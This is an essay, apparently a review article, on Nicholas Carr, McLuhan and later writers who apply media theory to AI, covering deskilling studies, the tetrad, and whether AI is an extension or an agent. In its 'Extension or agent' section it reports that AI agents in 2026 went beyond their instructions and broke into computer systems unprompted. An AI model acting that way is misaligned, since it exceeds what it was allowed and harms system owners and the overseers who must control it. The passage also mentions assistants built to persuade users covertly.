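One of Carr's best examples is a study of 16 London taxi drivers with between two and 42 years of experience. British researchers scanned their brains and found that the posterior hippocampus, which handles spatial knowledge, was much larger than in a comparison group and tended to be larger in drivers who had worked longer. The front part of the hippocampus was smaller, and further tests suggested that this might have made the drivers worse at some other memory tasks. The study supports the idea that one skill can grow at the expense of another. Carr also infers that the posterior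 hippocampus must have shrunk when people came to rely on maps, but he has no brain scans of those people to confirm it.

Carr also describes an experiment in which researchers taught monkeys to pick up food with pliers and found that the animals' brains began to treat the pliers as fingers. This closely fits McLuhan's idea that tools are extensions of the body. But in this line of research, the brain areas controlling the hand that held the tool grew, which is an odd result if tools numb what they extend.

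Carr relied on psychologists Diana DeStefano and Jo-Anne LeFevre's 2005 survey of hypertext experiments. Lucas summarises the problem with hypertext as overhead, because the reader has to decide at every link whether to keep reading or leave, and deciding uses attention that could have gone to the text.

Carr's evidence that such habits last comes largely from a 2009 Stanford study of media multitasking, or using several media at once. Clifford Nass and his colleagues gave cognitive tests to heavy and light multitaskers. The main test of distraction had only about 20 people in each group. The heavy multitaskers were more easily distracted and had less control over their working memory. Nass called them "suckers for irrelevancy". The study could not show whether multitasking caused these differences, because people who are easily distracted may multitask more.

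The result has not held up well. In *Cognitive control in media multitaskers* (2017), Wisnu Wiradhany and Mark Nieuwenstein tried twice to replicate it, and only five of their 14 tests showed a significant effect in the expected direction. They also pooled 39 results from the published research and found a weak link between multitasking and distractibility, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

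The evidence better supports Carr's preference for paper. Pablo Delgado and colleagues' *Don't throw away your printed books* (2018) combined 54 studies with more than 170,000 participants and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on screens, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap was wider when readers were short of time. It did not appear in studies that used only stories, so the finding supports Carr's case more for textbooks than for novels like *War and Peace*. The studies compared how well people understood a text on paper or on a screen, so they can't test Carr's alarming claim that years of reading on screens leave people less able to read a book.

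### Pinker and Lucas object

In *Mind Over Mass Media*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) dismissed the worry as another moral panic. He agreed that learning changes the brain, since "it's not as if the information is stored in the pancreas", but denied that experience can rebuild the brain's basic capacities. People who practice word puzzles get better at word puzzles and almost nothing else, so he didn't expect watching quick cuts to make people think in quick cuts. He also pointed out that scientists constantly use email and PowerPoint, yet science was flourishing. For people who felt distracted, he suggested measures such as turning off the phone at dinner.

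Carr answered within days in *Steven Pinker and the Internet*. He argued that scientific output is a poor measure of the mind as a whole, because electronic media might sharpen some abilities, such as spotting visual patterns, while eroding others, such as reading complex narratives critically. He then argued that Pinker's point about practice supported his own case, because if people get better only at what they practise, it matters that Americans were spending more than eight hours a day looking at screens and about 20 minutes reading print.

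This is a good reply, but it weakens Carr's argument. If practice has narrow effects, skimming web pages shouldn't by itself damage the ability to read a novel. The damage would come from not reading novels. That worry is plausible, but it would apply equally to someone who gave up books for gardening, and it doesn't depend on neuroscience or McLuhan. To support the stronger claim, Carr has to show that screen habits carry over into the rest of life, and for that he was relying on work like the Stanford study.

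Lucas, writing in 2012, was more sympathetic to Carr, but his criticism was in some ways more damaging. He found Carr's neurological argument compelling as far as it went, but thought Carr had adopted the "standpoint of the user-interface designer", who sees only a person and a device. Carr's ideal reader is someone like Nathaniel Hawthorne, sitting undisturbed in the Massachusetts countryside. Most people can't read like that for reasons that have little to do with hyperlinks, such as insecure jobs and work that continues at home. Lucas makes the same point about the printing press. Gutenberg was trying to meet an existing demand, since commercial production of manuscripts had been growing since the end of the twelfth century to supply readers around the new universities.

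Carr anticipates the charge of determinism in the book, where he accepts that economics, politics and demography affect which tools people adopt. Lucas acknowledges this but replies that Carr never says how much weight each factor should carry. Lucas is right, because without such an estimate, a reader who agrees that people concentrate less than they used to still can't tell whether to blame web browsers or employers.

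### From autopilots to chatbots

Carr's work on automation returns to the example of the power loom with better evidence. In a 2013 Atlantic essay, published the year before his book *The Glass Cage*, he described two air crashes in which pilots used to automated flying were unprepared to take control properly in an emergency. The New Atlantis quotes his conclusion that automation can take "a toll on the performance and talents" of people who rely on it. Carr also attacks what a reviewer for LSE calls the "substitution myth", the belief that handing routine chores to software frees the mind for higher things. He was less convincing about remedies. Another review, the Christian Science Monitor's *'The Glass Cage' asks*, notes that he found designers trying to build software that works with people's abilities, but that their solutions seemed minor compared with the problems he had described.

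In "The Myth of Automated Learning" (2025), Carr applies this argument to students. A pilot already has a skill to lose, but a student who leaves the writing to a chatbot may never acquire one, and Carr considers this a worse threat to education than cheating. Eric Leake, interviewing Carr in *Writing, Friction, and Ghoulish AI* (2025), summarises his broader complaint that digital technology often reduces complex activities to frictionless, superficial ones.

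Carr opened his newsletter, New Cartographies, in 2024 with "Dead Labor, Dead Speech", as Nielsen's *We're All Content Creators for Machines* noted at the time. The title adapts Marx, who called capital dead labour. In a passage quoted on ayjay's blog (2024), Carr says that the dead speech of chatbots won't replace living speech everywhere, but he wonders whether the human qualities of speech will survive competition with a labour-saving alternative. McLuhan came close to this subject when, just after his warning about the lease, he compared the lease to handing over the common speech to a private corporation. A company that trains a chatbot on what millions of people have written, and then charges for its sentences, is doing something very similar.

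In a later instalment, Carr discusses *Shy Girl*, a novel that its publisher cancelled because the prose seemed to be written by AI. Honest writers now fall under suspicion too, a condition he calls "AI smog". The episode is mild evidence against his fear that people will settle for dead speech, since readers who didn't care who wrote a book would not ask.

Some of Carr's recent writing still follows McLuhan closely. Nielsen quotes Carr's observation that the people who remember what a technology took away eventually die, leaving only a sense of what it brought, so that "progress covers its tracks". This applies McLuhan's idea of numbness to generations, and it is more believable than the original because it doesn't require anyone's nerves to shut down. *The Erasive Age* (Nielsen, 2025) quotes another essay, in which Carr argues that media companies profit by putting themselves between people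 and the world, and extends the argument to people who use AI to understand the world and structure their thoughts.

But Carr now turns to other thinkers as well. In early 2025 he wrote an essay on the economic historian Harold Innis, who warned that "enormous improvements in communication have made understanding more difficult". Carr makes roughly the same argument in his book *Superbloom*, published the same year. Turning to Innis isn't much of a break with McLuhan, who drew heavily on Innis's work, as Carr pointed out in 2011.

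Carr moves further from McLuhan when he draws on the German philosopher Günther Anders. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* reproduces Carr's account of Anders's idea that people have handed so much design and manufacture to machines that they can't take pride in the products, which seem alien and superior to them. McLuhan's Narcissus also failed to recognise something of his own, but he was entranced by it, while Anders's consumers feel ashamed. Anders's idea probably fits chatbots better, at least for anyone who has watched one do in seconds what took them years to learn.

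Carr (2026), in *Operation Gaslight*, a review for The New Atlantis, asks whether readers feel less manipulated by "the information state" than they did two years earlier. The question has more to do with McLuhan's lease than with the brain. The *Articles* page on Carr's website lists "How Big Tech Killed Literary Culture" for the same year. Editors often write headlines, but in this one the blame falls on companies, whereas in 2010 Carr blamed the decline of the literary mind on a medium. The focus on companies is closer to what Lucas had been asking for.

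## Writers on AI take up McLuhan

### An environment rather than a tool

Carr now puts much of the blame on companies, but most of the writers who apply McLuhan to AI still focus on the medium itself. L. M. Sacasas, who writes The Convivial Society, a newsletter on technology and moral life, does so most forcefully. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, Sacasas (2026) argues that AI is an environment surrounding its users, so they can't protect themselves by using it well. He says an environment absorbs people, who can't put it down as they would a tool. He quotes McLuhan, who called it "the numb stance of the technological idiot" to think that only the use of a medium matters.

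Sacasas is answering the common advice to treat AI as a researcher, tutor and editor. He takes his best argument from Charley Johnson, who points out that people can reject every suggestion a chatbot makes and still end up with something they would not have come up with alone. Someone who asks for five titles for a talk, dislikes them all and writes a sixth has probably still judged it against the five. Asking the chatbot for a counterargument doesn't solve this, because the user didn't come up with that either. But all of this is also true of a human editor, and people still think it matters how a writer uses an editor.

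Sacasas's evidence is thin, and he calls some of it anecdotal. A reader at a company with 600,000 employees told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing "the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one". A computer scientist said over lunch that he could feel his own judgment shifting. The second story is evidence against numbness because the man noticed the change, as Carr's self-diagnosing bloggers did. Sacasas also says that care is "beside the point" and that confidence in it probably makes things worse. Little could then count against his theory, because it treats reports of harm as confirmation and the lack of them as numbness.

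The contrast between tools and environments comes more from Ivan Illich, the social critic and former priest, than from McLuhan. Late in life, Illich decided that an age of tools had given way to an age of systems, which nobody can stand outside. McLuhan didn't make this distinction and would have called the wheel an environment too. Sacasas also follows Illich in recommending a disciplined, almost monastic training of the senses as a remedy. But if such training helps, how people approach AI does matter. In a footnote, Sacasas quotes an opposing view from the historian Leo Marx, who held that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen" and that crediting it with power relieves citizens of difficult decisions.

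Sacasas is more persuasive about what neutrality means. Pope Leo's encyclical on AI argues that technology is not neutral because the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it" pass their own traits on to it. The philosopher Antón Barba-Kay, whom Sacasas quotes, replies that this is exactly what people mean when they call a technology neutral. He is right about "use" but less right about "devise" and "finance", because a chatbot that a company has built to keep people talking is not neutral for its users, whatever they intend.

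Two better-known writers invoke McLuhan more loosely. John Battelle, one of Wired's first editors, spends most of *Product, Platform, Interface, Medium, Language* (Battelle, 2026) trying out names for AI. He almost settles on "operating system", partly because his son used Claude to build a customer database for his company in less than a day. He then finds that AI fits McLuhan's definition of a medium, "any extension of ourselves", but chooses "language", which McLuhan also counted as a medium. He never argues that AI's form matters more than its answers.

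Seth Godin's *Media and messages* (2026) comes closer to that argument without mentioning AI. Godin, who writes about marketing, says that cheap portable radios with headphones let teenagers listen without their parents, which made the success of Chuck Berry and the Beatles possible. FM stations, he says, then needed something other than AM hits. He expects "the biggest shuffling of media in our history" to change messages again. The chronology is a little off, because Berry had his first hit in 1955, before Sony's pocket radio reached American shops. Godin's claim that a new medium changes which songs succeed is also milder than McLuhan's claim that it changes the listener.

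### What McLuhan said about computers

McLuhan said almost nothing about AI, so none of these writers can quote him on it. William Kuhns, who compiled the estate's collection of quotations, has tried to read everything McLuhan produced. In *The Fourth Brain*, Kuhns (2024) reports finding one mention of artificial intelligence by name. The mention is in a 1978 draft of a speech, where McLuhan introduces a quotation from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky by naming the MIT laboratory where Minsky worked.

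McLuhan said a lot about computers, however. In a 1967 article for Look magazine, he and George Leonard predicted that a worldwide network would bring students all of mankind's factual knowledge "in a matter of minutes or seconds". The brain would then no longer have to store particular facts, and "the uses of memory will shift". McLuhan welcomed this. A year earlier he had told the journalist Mike Wallace that the computer's real job would be discovery, not retrieval. He complained that people were giving it only old jobs, which he compared to fitting a buggy-whip holder to the first motor car. He was gloomier about personal records, writing in 1970 that the more data banks store about people, "the less we exist".

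Kuhns usually signals when he moves from quoting to guessing. In *McLuhan on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Kuhns (2024) calls his arrangement of the passages a "Guessembly", and the headings about AI are his own. Under one about aligning AI with human goals, he places a 1966 letter to Life magazine in which McLuhan, writing about technologies in general, hoped that "lively dialogue" with them could enlist them on the side of traditional values. In *The Fourth Brain*, Kuhns writes "I believe" before saying that McLuhan would have seen AI as speeding a return to tribal culture, and "I read McLuhan here" before presenting the idea in his title, that advanced AI will become a new layer on top of the human brain.

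The online collection is less careful. In its introduction, Kuhns says that McLuhan "addressed the challenge of Artificial Intelligence" in 1964, but the line he quotes, "The future work of mankind is to achieve relevance", doesn't mention AI. Kuhns also says he has never seen McLuhan treat the computer as a potential threat to humanity. That is hard to reconcile with McLuhan's letter to Maritain about the Anti-Christ, since the electric environment he condemned there presumably included computers.

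### The four questions

McLuhan also left a method that people can apply to technologies he never saw. In the early 1970s he and his son Eric were revising *Understanding Media*, partly to answer critics who called it unscientific. They looked for statements that held for every medium and found four. The publisher rejected the revision, and the results came out only in 1988, after McLuhan's death, as *Laws of Media*.

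In *Laws of (New) Media*, his grandson Andrew McLuhan explains the four statements, which the McLuhans called a tetrad and also phrased as questions. He says every technology enhances some human power, makes something obsolete, brings back something older in a new form, and reverses its effect when people push it too far. The highway, for example, enhances travel. It made commuter trains obsolete, along with the neighbourhood where people both lived and worked, and with too many cars it turns into a traffic jam. For a long time he couldn't think what the highway brought back, until a frozen creek reminded him that rivers had been the highways before anyone built roads.

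Around 1989, Eric McLuhan answered the questions for the personal computer in *The New Science and the Old*, and his answers were mostly about writing. They are useful to compare with plausible answers for an AI writing assistant.

| Question | Personal computer, c. 1989 | AI writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What does it enhance? | Ease of composing prose | Speed of producing a passable draft |
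| What does it make obsolete? | Drafts, the linear approach, the secretary | The writer's own first draft, routine copywriting |
| What does it bring back? | The creative streak | Dictation to a secretary |
| What does it turn into at its limit? | Endless tinkering, doing one's own typing | A writer who can't begin without it |

Researchers can easily test the answer about speed by giving half of a group the assistant, timing everyone, and having judges grade the texts without knowing which were written with help. The answer about copywriting is harder to test because McLuhan used "obsolete" in a peculiar way. He said in 1971 that calling the book obsolete meant that it was "acquiring ever new uses". If obsolete things can flourish, no count of copywriting jobs could prove the answer wrong.

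No experiment could settle which older role the AI assistant brings back. The secretary is a pleasing answer because Eric McLuhan thought the personal computer had made secretaries obsolete, but the medieval scribe or the politician's ghostwriter would fit just as well.

The answer about a writer who can't begin can be tested if someone specifies beforehand how much use counts as the limit and what would show a reversal. Traffic engineers can do this for a road by measuring how many cars get through as more join it. Without such a standard, almost any change can pass for a reversal. For example, *The digital age’s reversion to pre-literate communication*, an essay adapted from media theorist Andrey Mir's 2025 book *The Digital Reversal*, lists facts reversing into fakes, patriarchy into feminism, and feminism into gender fluidity.

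The laws are harder to test than the answers. Eric McLuhan called them "verifiable statements" and invited readers to find a single exception. In a 1975 article in the estate's collection, Kuhns reports Marshall McLuhan's explanation that he called them laws because nobody had yet disproved them. But Eric also advised people to consider every possible answer and use the "resonances" among them to pick the best, and Andrew says that in one sense there is no right answer. People who follow that procedure will rarely find an exception. Eric did set one limit, saying that the questions work only for things people make and not for a mountain or a bird's nest. Yet a nest plainly enhances the warmth of the bird's body, so at least one of the questions works there too. The questions are good for noticing side effects, but they predict very little until someone commits to an answer.

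### Does AI dull the thinking it extends?

Several writers give the same answer about reversal. *Updating McLuhan* (Barrientos-Báez, Barceló-Sánchez and Caldevilla-Domínguez, 2026) argues that AI extends the mind by taking over summary, synthesis and writing, and that heavy reliance on it reverses this extension into "cognitive atrophy", a weakening of memory, attention and critical thinking. The paper presents this as a finding, but it compares concepts and collected no data on anyone's thinking. Its main support includes Carr's 2010 book and a 2011 study of how people remember things they can look up, both published more than ten years before ChatGPT. It also wrongly credits Culkin's line about tools to *Understanding Media*.

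The idea that artefacts weaken what they replace is older than McLuhan. De Stefano's *Rethinking Alsberg* traces it to Paul Alsberg, who argued in 1922 that people's tools take over functions from their bodies. De Stefano applies the idea to language models.

*How AI Shapes Us*, an essay in the magazine 421, is more specific about what people might lose. It says that part of thinking happens in the act of writing, so a person who hands over the writing may hand over some of the thinking. The essay also looks for a gain, as McLuhan would have, and finds it in "orchestration", the skill of asking questions and connecting the results, like a conductor. But conductors generally spend years learning an instrument first, which makes the comparison less comforting.

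Three studies from 2025 test parts of this. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The effect is large, but the groups were small, and people find it hard to remember sentences they didn't compose. The result shows that the ChatGPT users had not absorbed their essays, but it doesn't show that their memories had got worse.

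Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who had only their books and notes. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, the same students scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. They did not think they had learned any less, which is the closest thing in these studies to McLuhan's numbness. But the experiment covered one subject over a few sessions and did not measure students' abilities years later.

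Another group in the experiment used the same language model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. These students did even better in practice and scored about the same on the exam as students without AI. McLuhan's readers can fairly say that the form of the tool made the difference, since the mathematics was the same. But teachers helped choose that form by writing the hints. The care that mattered here came from the people who set up the chatbot rather than the students using it, and Sacasas's argument about vigilant users doesn't address that.

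Both experiments studied people learning or composing something new, but McLuhan's claim was about a faculty that people already have. The best test of that claim comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. They compared experienced doctors' examinations without the software before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop is worrying because this skill saves lives, but the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of it. The software also recognises images rather than writing text, so the result applies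 to chatbots only by analogy.

Together these studies make the modest version of the numbing claim fairly credible. People who let AI do a task often learn less from it, and skilled people may get worse at doing it unaided. None of the studies found a general decline in thinking, and the results with the hint-giving chatbot suggest that designers can prevent at least some of the harm.

### Extension or agent

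Another objection is that AI isn't an extension of anyone. In *McLuhan Today*, Fawzi Cheriti (2025) argues that McLuhan's framework underestimates media with "agency-like qualities". Television carries programmes that people have made, whereas an AI system generates, filters and sometimes decides the content, which makes it "both channel and actor". Cheriti therefore proposes a theory of AI as an "active medium" that writes with its users and changes its messages as it transmits them.

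Part of this rests on a misreading. Cheriti says that AI challenges McLuhan because it is far from a neutral channel, but McLuhan denied throughout his career that any channel was neutral. He also partly recognised that computers generate things. In 1978, in a line Kuhns preserves, he called the computer the only technology that "lives on, and produces, the same material". Cheriti's examples, such as ChatGPT and personalised news feeds, are also fairly modest, since someone still has to type the request or open the feed.

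The objection has become stronger since Cheriti made it, because in 2026 AI agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions, and some broke into computer systems without being told to.

McLuhan's answer is in a passage from *Understanding Media* that Kuhns quotes in full. He wrote that even a conscious computer would be an extension of human consciousness, as a telescope extends the eyes or a ventriloquist's dummy extends the ventriloquist. He never made obedience part of his definition of a medium. In his examples, Narcissus serves his reflection and an executive serves the clock, and he thought whole societies had lost control of their media without noticing. On this view, a disobedient agent is still a medium, because people built it out of human language to do work that human minds used to do. Its disobedience might even be a good example of the loss of control he warned about.

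This reply works only as a matter of definition. If a conscious computer would still count as an extension, nothing an agent does could show that it isn't one. The dummy is also a poor comparison, because it falls silent when the ventriloquist leaves, while an agent can work all night unattended. Kuhns wonders in *The Fourth Brain* whether McLuhan was hinting, perhaps subliminally, that a dummy might go rogue. Nothing in the passage suggests this, and McLuhan seems to have chosen the dummy to make the opposite point.

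Calling an agent an extension also leaves out much of what people need to know about it. When an agent breaks into a database, investigators have to ask what it was trying to do, who gave it access and who could have stopped it. Nobody has to ask about a railway's intentions to understand how it changes a town over decades. McLuhan's four questions help with such slow changes in how people live and think, but they were never meant for single acts. Cheriti is right that a theory of AI has to cover those as well.

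Mir tries to keep McLuhan's framework while making room for an AI that acts for itself. He calls AI a medium that is its own environment and says all it lacks is a user. He suggests that people might merge with it, or that it might become a "self-user". In the second case, McLuhan's idea that media extend people would fail, because the system would no longer be extending anybody. Mir expects something like this, but he infers it from his pattern of reversals, which fits too many outcomes to support a forecast.

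Louis Rosenberg (2026), a virtual reality pioneer, describes a more immediate problem, though he doesn't mention McLuhan. He contrasts a bicycle, which leaves its rider in control, with an AI assistant in glasses or an earbud. The assistant observes what the wearer does, offers advice and adjusts it to the wearer's reaction. McLuhan's canoeist was a servomechanism in a similar loop, but no third party owned the canoe. Rosenberg says it is unclear whether the user, the assistant or the company that deployed it is in control. He wants lawmakers to ban most such loops meant to talk people into things they did not ask for help with, and to make assistants disclose when they are speaking for a sponsor.
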